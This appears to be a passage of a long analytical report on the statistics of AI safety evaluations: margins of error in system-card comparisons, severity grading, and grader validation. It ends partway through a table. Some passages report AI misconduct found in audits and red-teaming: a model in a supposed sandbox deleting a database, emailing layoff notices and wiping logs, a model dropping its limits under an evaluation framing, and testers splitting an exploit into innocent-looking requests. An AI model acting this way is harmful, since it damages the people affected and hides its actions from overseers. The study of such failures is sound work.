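With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5 scored 100% and Fable 5.1 scored 94% (± 7%). Anthropic prints no margin for the 100%, and the usual formula gives zero, but that doesn't mean Fable 5 never fails. For 50 acceptable conversations out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. For 47 out of 50, it runs from 84% to 98%, while the published margin would extend to 101%. A split at least as uneven as no failures against three would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so these scores aren't good evidence that Fable 5.1 is worse.

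This category has the widest margins of error of the three with published multi-turn figures, even though a bad answer could contribute to a death. The low scores contribute, because results vary most when the rate is near 50%, but the main reason is the small number of conversations. With 160 conversations instead of 50, the margin at a rate of 60% would be under 8 points.

### One model measured twice

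The Fable 5.1 card contains an accidental check on these margins. When it introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic explained that they are the same underlying model. They differ in the safeguards around it, which these tests leave out. Without a system prompt, then, the two sets of scores should be two measurements of one model:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 89% ± 5 | 88% ± 5 | 1 |
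| Suicide and self-harm | 54% ± 14 | 58% ± 14 | 4 |
| Election integrity | 93% ± 5 | 88% ± 6 | 5 |

One model produced two election integrity scores five points apart. This gap is as large as the child safety drop from Mythos 5 to Fable 5.1, and the two pairs of scores have the same margins. A gap of this size can therefore arise without any change in the model.

Whether a model appears to have regressed can also depend on which predecessor is the baseline. Fable 5.1 scored 90% on election integrity, three points below Mythos 5 and two points above Fable 5.

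Since both scores are for the same model, evaluators can average them to get a more precise baseline. For child safety, the average is 88.5%, and the drop to Fable 5.1 becomes 4.5 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Averaging barely helps because most of the remaining uncertainty is in Fable 5.1's score, which comes from a single set of conversations.

All three gaps are about the size expected from the published margins. This suggests that the margins describe the variation between runs reasonably well, although three pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. The check can't show whether the margins are too narrow for claims about a whole category, because both sets of conversations presumably came from the same scenarios. An unrepresentative set of scenarios would have affected both scores equally.

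### Regressions that developers name

Anthropic does report some declines in the Fable 5.1 card. It describes multi-turn results without a system prompt as comparable to those of Mythos 5, but with "worse performance in tracking and surveillance, biological weapons, and violent extremism." It adds that the claude.ai system prompt and its production safeguards reduce these regressions. The card's opening summary mentions only "some differences," and the affected categories are named only in the detailed results.

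In the summary of the next card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but regressed in tracking and surveillance and in influence operations. Results were comparable for child safety and mental health, and slightly lower for election integrity but within the margin of error.

Tracking and surveillance appears in both lists. Two models from different lines did worse than their predecessors in this category within a month, which is harder to put down to chance than a single decline. The newer models may share a training change that affects how they treat such requests. But the two comparisons probably use many of the same scenarios, so a few that happen to suit the older models could explain both results. The scenarios for this category are also fairly new, since Anthropic updated them for Sonnet 5 to keep up with changing threats. In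 the biological weapons category, by contrast, Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor and Opus 5.5 did better.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its text how large a drop must be before it names a regression. If the rule is statistical significance, a category with 160 conversations and a starting rate of 90% would need a drop of about seven points. Smaller declines would go unnamed, and readers might assume nothing had changed in those categories. If Anthropic instead names the categories with the largest drops, some of the named regressions are probably noise.

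Large single-prompt tests show smaller declines. Across all 16 policy areas, the share of harmless answers without a system prompt fell from 97.09% (± 0.20%) for Mythos 5 to 94.67% (± 0.73%) for Fable 5.1, a drop of 2.4 points with a margin of error below one point. In the card's summary, Anthropic acknowledges a decline. It traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but described in detail how to make the injection safer.

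But the wording can be inconsistent even when the data are precise. On single prompts about disordered eating, the harmless rate fell from 97.88% (± 0.66%) to 95.69% (± 0.96%). These intervals don't overlap, and the share of answers that failed doubled, from 2.1% to 4.3%. Yet Anthropic writes in the section on eating disorders that the new model "performed comparably" to Mythos 5. Perhaps it considered a two-point change too small to matter, especially since the rate on claude.ai was above 99%. That would be reasonable, but it is different from finding no detectable change. Elsewhere, the card lists disordered eating as a smaller contributor to the gap with Opus 5.

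In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI also noted a decline on self-harm requests that included images. A single overall safety score would probably have hidden this change because it was limited to one category and one type of input.

### How much the declines matter

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews Anthropic's system cards on the blog thezvi, saw "some noticeable slippage" in the safety results of Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, and found it odd that Anthropic had allowed it. But Mowshowitz was not worried, since most of the rates were still very high and the model may often have been right where the rubric was wrong.

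High pass rates do limit the total number of failures, but a fall from 99% to 98% is easy to overlook even though it doubles them. Pass rates are also much lower on some tests than on others. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 95% of harmful single prompts, but it failed in about one in six child safety conversations and in 40% of those about suicide and self-harm.

Some evidence suggests that the rubrics are too strict. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful single prompts as deliberately conservative. Many of the answers it flagged on illegal drugs discouraged drug use but failed because they included practical detail. A public health worker might prefer some of those answers to a plain refusal.

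A rubric that is too strict lowers the scores of both versions, but it creates a regression only if the new version does more of what the rubric wrongly penalizes. The drop then reflects a real change in behavior, and the disagreement is about whether that change is bad. Experts could judge whether the new version's failures are more defensible than the old version's by reading failed conversations from both without knowing which was which. A developer who finds a mistake in the rubric can correct it and grade both versions again.

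Mowshowitz asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind in its assessments of biological and cyber risks. The same question applies to child safety. If Anthropic had decided in advance that a measured drop of five points required more testing, it would have run another round of test conversations after seeing the result for Fable 5.1. Without such a rule, a developer can cite "within the margin of error" to justify a release after almost any result from a small test.

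Mowshowitz also suspects that the official error bars on Anthropic's index of general capabilities are much too wide. Safety comparisons could likewise be more precise than they appear, because pairing the two versions' results by scenario may give a smaller margin of error for their difference than the separate margins suggest. Anthropic could calculate that margin, but readers who have only the two overall percentages can't.

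### What readers need to check a comparison

The calculations above use guessed sample sizes and assume that every "±" means the same thing. Even within one table, the margins for single prompts without a system prompt imply about 26,000 answers from Fable 5 but only about 3,600 from Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have tested the new model on fewer prompts or calculated its margin differently.

A report that let readers check a claim about a small regression would include:

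- **Counts.** The number of acceptable conversations and the total, such as 134 of 160. Rounded percentages can hide differences of a conversation or two, which matter when there are only 50.
- **Scenarios.** The number of scenarios, how many conversations came from each, and each version's result in each scenario.
- **The difference.** The change between versions with its own confidence interval, the method used to calculate it, and whether that method accounts for clustering.
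- **The decision rule.** The largest decline the developer would tolerate and the size of drop it would name as a regression, both fixed before testing.
- **All the comparisons.** Results for every category tested, including those with no apparent change, so that readers can allow for false alarms.
- **Changes to the test.** Any new simulated user, grader, rubric or scenarios, along with new scores for at least one model from the previous report.

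Results by scenario would add the most, because the same overall scores can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a developer runs both versions through sixteen scenarios, with ten conversations each, and the number of acceptable conversations falls from 142 to 134. If all eight additional failures occur in one scenario, a paired comparison gives a drop of 5 points with a margin of about 11, so the decline may be specific to that scenario. If eight scenarios each have one additional failure, the drop is still 5 points but the margin is less than 3, which is good evidence that the new version is worse across the category.

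Developers have a good reason to keep the scenarios secret. Published scenarios could end up in training data and inflate later scores, and malicious users could learn from them which approaches work. But a developer can number the scenarios and publish the results for each without describing them.

Running more conversations would take more work than improving the reports. Raising the child safety test from 160 to 730 conversations per version would more than quadruple the work of generating and grading them, and the developer would have to repeat this in every category. The developer could reduce this work by running the larger test only where the first round shows a drop, as in the two-stage procedure described earlier. The report could then give both results and state that the second came from new conversations.

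## How severity changes the reading of release reports and audits

Developers also describe the failures in their release reports, and some outside auditors grade how severe each one was. In several published cases, these descriptions and grades shaped the conclusion at least as much as the number of failures did.

### Failed and borderline answers about elections

In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published results from a multi-turn election integrity test that it had already run internally for a couple of releases. In each of the test's twelve scenarios, a simulated user makes gradually escalating requests, for example to target voters by psychological profile, to get code that helps clone an elected official's voice, or to package invented election claims as viral posts. Anthropic runs each scenario ten times, varying the user's persona and the length of the conversation,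 for a total of 120 conversations.

In the card's summary, Anthropic writes that Opus 5 "produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8." In the detailed section, it calls this a qualitative finding and bases it partly on a separate set of prompts with ambiguous context. The scores show almost no difference between the two models:

| Model | Without a system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
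|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 90% ± 4 | 93% ± 3 |
| Opus 5 | 91% ± 4 | 91% ± 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 91% ± 4 | 87% ± 4 |
| Fable 5 | 88% ± 6 | 91% ± 5 |

Anthropic doesn't publish separate counts of failed and borderline conversations, or explain whether a borderline conversation counts as appropriate. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the comparison under each rule, but they can work out some limits. In the tests without a system prompt, the margins of error are consistent with 240 conversations for each Opus model, because Anthropic combines runs with and without thinking. If that total is right, 21 or 22 of Opus 5's conversations were not appropriate, compared with 23 to 25 of Opus 4.8's.

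If the published rates count borderline conversations as failures, Opus 5 leads by one point, with a margin of error of about five points. If borderline conversations counted as passes instead, the rates alone would be consistent with anything from a ten-point lead for Opus 5 to a nine-point deficit, since either model's failures might all be borderline. Anthropic's remark narrows this range. If Opus 5 had fewer borderline conversations as well as fewer failures overall, it had at most three fewer clear failures out of 240 conversations. Even zero clear failures against three would not be a statistically significant difference (p is about 0.25).

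If the published rates count borderline conversations as passes, they include an unknown number of them, and a stricter rule would lower both models' scores. Opus 5 would still score higher if it had fewer borderline conversations and fewer failing ones. But Anthropic may have meant the combined total, or may have seen the difference mainly in the ambiguous prompts. Publishing the borderline and failing rates for each model would settle the question.

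Opus 5 scored two points lower than Opus 4.8 with the claude.ai prompt, so the summary's claim doesn't clearly hold for the consumer product. This difference is also well within the margin of error. There were only twelve scenarios, so the true margins for the whole category are probably wider than the published ones.

Anthropic ran the test again for Fable 5.1, which scored 90% (± 5%) without a system prompt and 88% (± 6%) with the claude.ai prompt. This card lists Fable 5's score with the prompt as 93%, up from 91% in July, although Anthropic had not announced a new model under that name in between. The apparent drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is therefore five points using this card's older score, or three using July's. The margin of error on either difference is almost eight points.

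The transcripts show why a borderline grade would be useful. In one conversation, a user repeatedly reworded a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Fable 5.1 refused each time, but while refusing it described how to make such a list. A grader looking only for refusals would pass this conversation, while one looking for useful information might fail it. In another conversation, Fable 5.1 helped with a novel scene about a deceptive phone call on polling locations, but left out the caller's script because it would work equally well outside the novel.

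Opus 5.5's election results were slightly lower than Opus 5's, but Anthropic doesn't mention in the card's summary whether the additional lapses were failed or borderline. A small decline would matter less if it came from answers like the one about the list than if it came from finished call scripts.

### What strict grading can explain

Anthropic grades responses to single harmful prompts strictly in order to reveal a wider variety of possible failures. Many of Fable 5.1's flagged answers discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

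Anthropic graded the older models under the same policy, so strictness can explain Fable 5.1's lower score only if the additional failures were mild. Without a system prompt, 5.33% of Fable 5.1's answers failed, compared with 2.91% of Mythos 5's. If all of Mythos 5's failures were real, 45% of Fable 5.1's would have to be harmless for the two rates to be equal. If a quarter of Mythos 5's failures were harmless, that share would rise to 59%. Anthropic's word "many" could mean a larger or smaller share.

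The same kind of answer also contributed to earlier and later declines in the harmless rate. The rate fell from 97.46% for Opus 4.8 to 96.34% for Opus 5, so the failure rate rose by 44%. Anthropic attributed this mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave more practical detail than harm reduction required. Anthropic reported that the rate fell slightly again for Opus 5.5, mainly because of drug questions.

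Each of these answers may be mild, but three releases in a row scored below their predecessors partly for the same reason. This repeated decline is a problem unless Anthropic decides that its rubric is wrong about these answers.

Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. Some of the extra detail may therefore come from a greater general willingness to answer, which helps many users with legitimate questions. Weighing that benefit against the additional failures requires an estimate of how much harm the failures do, which the harmless rate doesn't provide.

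### What expert reviewers found in the transcripts

Anthropic's policy experts also read the multi-turn transcripts and found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped more than it should have but still declined the most harmful steps. In conversations about influence operations, for instance, it helped with legitimate campaign messages but declined to write a coordinated posting schedule or to invent past activity that would make the accounts look like they belonged to independent people.

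The reviewers' judgment played a larger part on child safety. Fable 5.1 sometimes accepted that a user had an academic or protective purpose and gave specific details about how abusers groom children. Anthropic argues that these details would not meaningfully help an abuser, because literature on protecting children is equally detailed. If that is right, some of the failures that lowered the model's score to 84% are less serious than a reader would assume from the score alone.

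Opus 5 had behaved similarly. In the July card, Anthropic also noted that the information was generally available, but added that a better answer would have limited the detail while the user's intent was unclear. An answer may give an abuser little new information and still show that the model is too trusting, which could matter more when the information is harder to find.

The July card also reports a retest of Opus 4.8 on the version of the child safety test that Anthropic used for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 scored 89% on this version, compared with 91% in its own card. Opus 5 scored 86%, so the decline on the same test is three points, with a margin of error of about five. Comparing the scores in each model's own card would give a decline of five points.

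Another child safety test shows how severity can make a few failures more important. Anthropic tested whether Fable 5.1 would help build or scale systems for producing or distributing child sexual abuse material. Under limited conditions, "a small number of responses" gave some technical assistance, and additional safeguards made them less frequent. Anthropic judged the model comparable to Mythos 5 but published no count. In such a serious category, readers would learn more from the number of these responses and the kind of help they gave than from an overall rate.

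Anthropic is stricter about suicide and self-harm than about the drug answers, where it treats discouragement as a reason to worry less. Fable 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. These statements always appeared in answers that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but Anthropic considers them undesirable whatever the surrounding text.

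This difference may be justified. A person in crisis may remember the sentence that confirms their belief and ignore the rest, whereas someone who asks about drugs may benefit from accurate safety information. But the cards don't give a general rule for when a warning or a supportive tone makes a lapse less severe, so outside graders could reasonably reach different totals from the same transcripts.

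Sometimes the only published evidence about conversations comes from experts who read them, as with Anthropic's multi-turn testing on disordered eating, for which it publishes no score. Its experts found that Fable 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to volunteer personal calorie figures to users who described binge eating or purging. Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate such figures for users who restricted their food, usually to persuade them to eat more. It also commented more readily on users' health from pictures of their bodies. Without counts, readers can't tell whether these changes make the model better or worse overall.

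### When partial help counts as harmful

In its influence-operations test, Anthropic counts partial help as harmful rather than as a sign of restraint. The test replaces an older one on influence operations and platform manipulation.

The rule suits this subject because a covert campaign consists largely of ordinary tasks, such as classifying posts or organizing data. A user who gets the messages, the audience analysis and the working code from the model may be able to write the posting schedule without its help, so refusing to provide the schedule would do little to stop the campaign.

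Under this rule, a conversation can fail even though the reviewers found something reassuring in it. A model that helps with deceptive messages but refuses to disguise the accounts has given partial help. The messages that Fable 5.1 wrote count as partial help only if they served the deception, and Anthropic describes them as legitimate. A failing grade and the reviewers' assessment can both be correct, since the model may have failed to stop early enough and still withheld the most damaging part.

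A drop in this category could therefore mean that the model fully helped with campaigns more often or that it partially helped more often. Anthropic reported a regression in influence operations for Opus 5.5, and its seriousness depends partly on which of these happened. Counting partial compliance can change results substantially. In the jailbreak experiments discussed earlier, it more than doubled one attack's success rate.

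Security testers showed how partial help can add up to an attack. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported eleven possible breaks after about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. In one, the model had found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the overall aim to Fable 5.1.

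Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). In the other four, the testers succeeded only with the help of a less capable model. In three of those four, that model assembled the exploit from general material that Fable 5.1 had provided. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results alone, which would make Fable 5.1's contribution small.

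Counting the eleven reports of partial help as breaks would exaggerate the danger, but counting zero breaks would hide how the testers used that help. Anthropic reported in July that the same company had completed one task on the earlier Opus 5 after about 100 hours of testing, using methods specific to that task. One completed attack may be more serious than eleven reports of partial help. But the two cards count different events, so we can't tell from them which model was safer.

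The influence-operations rule is consistent with the treatment of these security sessions if intent determines what counts as harmful help. The simulated user in the influence-operations test gradually reveals the deception, which gives the model a chance to detect it, while the security testers hid their aim throughout. But an answer can do a victim the same damage whether or not the model detected its purpose. A developer might grade the model more leniently when the aim was hidden and still use the result to improve other safeguards.

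### Worst cases in an audit of Claude's constitution

Outside researchers have graded the severity of violations and published each model's violation rate and worst case. They divided Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and behavior the company wants from Claude, into 205 testable rules called tenets. They used Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, to generate adversarial conversations of up to 30 turns. A grader scored each transcript on 38 dimensions, and a Claude model then reviewed the flagged transcripts to confirm which contained real violations.

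| Model | Transcripts | Flagged | Confirmed | Violation rate | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 20 | 4 | 2.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 238 | 20 | 7 | 2.9% | 9 of 10 |
| Opus 4.5 | 204 | 25 | 9 | 4.4% | 9 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 45 | 15 | 7.3% | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 73 | 33 | 12.4% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 53 | 31 | 15.0% | 10 of 10 |

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 have similar violation rates, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The Wilson intervals run from 0.8% to 4.9% for Sonnet and from 1.4% to 5.9% for Opus. The gap between their worst severities, 6 and 9, looks much larger, but each of those scores comes from a single transcript.

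A model with more violations has more chances to produce the worst one. If the severities of the two models' eleven violations came from the same distribution, the most severe would belong to Opus 4.6 about 64% of the time (7 of 11), ignoring ties. Sonnet 4.6 may also have avoided a violation as bad as Opus 4.6's worst by chance. If it produced one in every 238 conversations on average, a sample of 205 would still contain none 42% of the time. The researchers ran most of these scenarios only once because of the cost, so they could not check how often the worst cases recurred.

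Worst-case severity also does little to distinguish the other models. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 all have a worst-case severity of 9, although Sonnet 4.5's violation rate is two and a half times Opus 4.6's. Once a model has one very severe violation, more violations of the same severity don't change its worst-case score.

The review of flagged transcripts also had a large effect on the comparison. Graders flagged 9.8% of Sonnet 4.6's transcripts and 8.4% of Opus 4.6's, so Opus looked slightly better before the review, but it looked slightly worse afterward. The order of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also reversed.

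The researchers ran similar tests against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behavior. GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort had 14 violations in 197 transcripts and a worst severity of 7. The chat version of GPT-5.2 had 11 violations but a worst severity of 10, because a system prompt describing a safety evaluation led it to abandon its most basic limits. The chat version looks safer by count but more dangerous by worst case, and the worst-case comparison depends on one scenario.

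Another score of 10 depends on how the grader interprets the rules. GPT-5 had access to tools in what its system prompt called a test sandbox. After the user claimed that nothing was real, GPT-5 deleted a customer database, emailed 523 employees that they had lost their jobs and wiped the system logs. The Model Spec requires models to assume that their actions have real effects unless explicitly told otherwise. A strict grader could argue that the model shouldn't take such actions on the basis of an unverified claim, while a lenient one could argue that the user had told it otherwise.

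If graders removed this transcript, GPT-5's violation rate, based on 197 transcripts, would fall only from 5.1% to 4.6%, but its worst severity might fall by several points. Because one disputed judgment can change the worst case this much, it works better as a reason to investigate than for ranking models. Evaluators can rerun the scenario many times and change its details to find out whether the behavior is common or depends on unusual wording.

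A mild worst case gives even less assurance, because the worst failure in a small test is only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. The audit flagged no violations of the constitution's absolute prohibitions by Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's own testing had found a case where the model recognized a chemical as fentanyl in its reasoning and still gave detailed guidance on making it.

### Whether severity is an excuse for lower scores

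One objection to severity grading is that it lets a developer explain away a disappointing score. The same objection applies to the written explanations in system cards. When a score rises, a developer has less reason to ask whether the remaining failures have become more serious or whether many answers barely passed.

The cards provide some support for this concern. When Fable 5.1's single-prompt score fell, Anthropic emphasized that its grading was conservative. When Fable 5.1's child safety score was lower than Mythos 5's, Anthropic argued that the grooming details gave no meaningful help. In both cases, it described mitigating features but didn't report how many failures had them. It also didn't say whether its experts knew which model had produced each transcript.

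But the experts also criticized models whose scores had risen. Opus 5 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.8 on suicide and self-harm in the same card, a difference within the margin of error, but Anthropic called Opus 5's handling of these conversations mixed. Its answers were often too long for someone in distress, sometimes validated fears about seeking help, and were more likely to speculate about a diagnosis. Fable 5.1's score also rose, and the experts still called its validation of self-harm a notable weakness.

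Anthropic also acknowledged in that card's summary that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in how they responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the regressions. Reporting these problems so prominently suggests that Anthropic did not use expert reading only to excuse its models.

Expert reviewers can also find harm that a simple rubric misses. When Opus 5 correctly refused to help with coordinated fake posts, it sometimes explained its reasons in enough detail to help the user anticipate how platforms detect such posts. A grader checking only whether the model complied might not notice that the explanation weakened the refusal.

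The evidence therefore supports using expert reading, but not as grounds for dismissing a measured decline. OpenAI faced a similar question with GPT-5.5, when tests showed a rise in answers that pretended to come from a human or were overconfident. It suggested that false positives might explain the rise and planned to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz accepted that this was possible but argued that a developer without time to investigate has to assume the worst.

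That is a sensible default for a release decision, although it could delay a harmless model if graders often make such mistakes. It also gives the developer a reason to check the explanation, for example by running the blind comparison of old and new failures suggested earlier.

### Which scales came before the results

Anthropic's framework for jailbreaks is the clearest example of a severity scale that predates a result. It grades jailbreaks by how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes to turn the method into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic set out these criteria in the July card and used them again for Fable 5.1 in September. Under these criteria, a method that works on one task after long manual effort is less serious than one that anyone can use on many tasks. But the cards illustrate only the highest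 grade, "critical," and don't give a formula for combining the criteria.

Anthropic used the election-integrity test internally before it published the Opus 5 results, so the test's basic pass mark probably predates those results. Readers can't check the remark about fewer borderline responses against a definition of "borderline," because Anthropic hasn't published one. The influence-operations rule on partial help appeared in the same card as the first results, so outsiders can't tell when Anthropic adopted it. There is little reason to suspect that Anthropic chose the rule to improve Fable 5.1's score, because it makes the test harder to pass.

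A result that reaches a threshold set in advance still has to be interpreted. Anthropic also runs a capability test, scored out of 32, of whether a model variant with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign by itself in a simulated social media environment. Based on this test, Anthropic concluded in July that Opus 5 was well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. In September, the variant of Fable 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated.

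The targets had been simulated in July as well. Treating the results differently is defensible, because a model that fails in an easy simulation would probably fail in reality, while success in a simulation is weaker evidence. But this limitation was known before Fable 5.1 was tested, so Anthropic could have specified in advance what further evidence it would collect if a model reached the range.

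The arguments about Fable 5.1's milder failures had even less of a framework. Anthropic set the strictness of its single-prompt grading by policy, but it published no rule for discounting answers that discourage drug use and did not define how much help would count as "meaningful" in the child safety conversations. Those judgments may be correct, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's experts for them.

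## How grader errors affect measured differences

Language models grade most multi-turn tests because experts can't read thousands of transcripts for every release. If a grader makes more mistakes on one version of a model than on another, these errors can make two equally safe versions look different or hide a real regression.

### How evaluators validate a grader

To validate a grader, evaluators ask experts to label a sample of conversations and compare those labels with the grader's. For their medication test, Jamil and Schmitt drew 50 conversations at random from each of the eight models. Two physicians labeled all 400 independently, without knowing which model had answered or what the grader had decided. They then resolved their disagreements together to produce the reference labels.

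The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of conversations on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict. It can be high even when the grader is poor at finding rare failures. Suppose experts find 16 failures in 160 conversations, and the grader catches eight of them and wrongly fails four acceptable conversations. The grader misses half of the failures but still agrees with the experts on 148 conversations, or 92.5%, compared with 90% for a grader that passes everything.

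Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several graders to confirm failures, gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sides gave verdicts independently, each at its own failure rate. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, Pₑ is 0.84 and kappa is 0.53. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of simulated counseling, has a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. Its grader agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of 100 dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

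Similar failure rates don't show that a grader is accurate. In *CompanionSafe*, GPT-4o marked 5.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's dialogues as failures and human annotators marked 4.7%, yet kappa was only 0.11. With about 129 dialogues, these figures are consistent with GPT-4o marking seven failures and the annotators six, with only one dialogue marked by both.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are, so evaluators should report sensitivity and specificity as well. Sensitivity is the share of truly failed conversations that the grader marks as failed, and specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. The totals that Jamil and Schmitt report imply that their grader caught 260 of 282 failed conversations (92%) and passed 114 of 118 acceptable ones (97%), with a kappa of 0.85. If the grader had the same error rates on a test where only 2% of conversations failed, kappa would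 drop to about 0.50, and almost two thirds of the conversations it marked as failed would be acceptable. Good results on a test with many failures therefore don't show that a grader will work well on a test with few.

For ordered grades, weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. On a four-level scale, a one-grade disagreement counts a third as much as a three-grade disagreement under linear weights, and a ninth as much under quadratic weights. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept false claims inserted into a conversation. Kappa for the severity of 120 replies was 0.80 without weights, 0.92 with linear weights and 0.97 with quadratic weights.

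### How errors create a false regression

The failure rate that a grader reports depends on the true rate and on both kinds of error:

observed failure rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose 10% of a model's conversations truly fail, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The observed failure rate is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 13.5%. A new version is just as safe but writes longer answers, which the grader wrongly flags more often, so specificity falls to 92%. The observed rate rises to 16.2%, a false regression of 2.7 points. Running more conversations wouldn't remove it, because a larger sample reduces only sampling error. With 10,000 conversations per version, the false regression would be highly statistically significant.

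When failures are rare, a small change in specificity affects the observed rate more than an equal change in sensitivity. In this example, losing one percentage point of specificity adds 0.9 points to the observed rate, while losing one point of sensitivity removes only 0.1. A large loss of sensitivity can still hide a regression. If the true failure rate rose to 12.5% while sensitivity fell to 73%, the observed rate would stay at 13.5%.

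Grader errors that are equally common in both versions shrink a real difference but don't create one. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.85 here. A true rise from 10% to 15% appears as a rise of 4.25 percentage points, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 1,140 independent conversations per version, instead of 683 with an error-free grader.

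It is uncertain how much an answer's length affects real graders. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found a weak correlation of 0.21 between the length of answers and how harmful its grader rated them. This alone doesn't show that length affected the ratings, because longer answers can also differ in content. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) padded answers without changing their meaning, which changed each of 11 graders' preference rates by less than 2.5%. Adding an apology changed the rates of five graders by more than 10%.

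Other style changes can also have large effects. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that rewriting answers as stories while keeping their meaning raised one grader's miss rate for harmful answers by 24 percentage points. Human judgments barely changed. A new version that apologizes less or writes in a different style could therefore score differently even if its answers are equally safe.

The number of replies can also matter. If a grader judges each reply separately and wrongly fails 1% of acceptable ones, a conversation with ten acceptable replies has about a 10% chance of failing by mistake, assuming the errors are independent.

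### Correcting the rate with expert labels

If evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. In the example it gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 10%. For the new version, evaluators have to use the new specificity of 92%. If they reuse the old 95%, the corrected rate is 13.2%, and the false regression grows from 2.7 to 3.2 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of expert labels for several models assumes the grader has the same error rates on all of them. Evaluators need to check that assumption when they compare two versions.

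Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' labels instead. One version of it calculates

expert failure rate in the labeled sample + λ × (grader's rate in the test − grader's rate in the labeled sample).

If the grader finds a higher failure rate in the labeled sample than in the test, the sample probably has more failures by chance, and the second term lowers the estimate. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

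Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains unbiased when the labeled sample differs from the test, for example by containing more failures, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Their variance formula adds the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity to the ordinary sampling error and divides the total by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². The table applies the formula to the running example, with 160 independent test conversations and a separate sample that has both expert labels and grader verdicts. The margins of error are approximate and in percentage points.

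| Method | 50 labeled conversations | 200 labeled conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Expert labels alone | 8.3 | 4.2 |

The uncorrected interval is narrow but is centered on 13.5% instead of the correct 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes this bias, but in this example it is less precise than using only the expert labels. It becomes useful when the grader labels far more conversations than the experts do, or when the expert-labeled sample isn't representative. If experts labeled all 160 test conversations, the margin of error would be 4.6 points.

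The margins also need to account for clustering. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, used the cluster bootstrap described earlier and drew new values for its grader's sensitivity and specificity for each resample. Safety evaluators could do the same, with scenarios as the clusters.

If a grader reports no failures, no formula can recover the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for commercial transaction agents that reported a failure rate of 0% in one batch of conversations. The true rate could have been low, or the grader could have missed every failure. Only independent human labels can distinguish these cases.

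When a regression is small, even a good validation sample may be too small to show that the grader's error rates differ between versions. Detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 92% with 80% power takes about 1,050 acceptable conversations per version. It takes less work to apply the blind expert reading suggested earlier to every conversation that the grader failed. In the running example, the grader would fail about 22 of the old version's 160 conversations and 26 of the new version's. The experts would find about 14 real failures in each group, so the false regression would disappear after they had read about 48 transcripts. This check doesn't find failures that the grader missed, so the experts also need to read a random sample of the conversations that the grader passed.

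### Agreement on failures and on their severity

Only a few studies report agreement on both the presence of a failure and its severity. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harm to disabled people, reports both for human annotators who labeled prompts. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters.

| Who agreed | Presence of failure or harm | Severity |
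|---|---|---|
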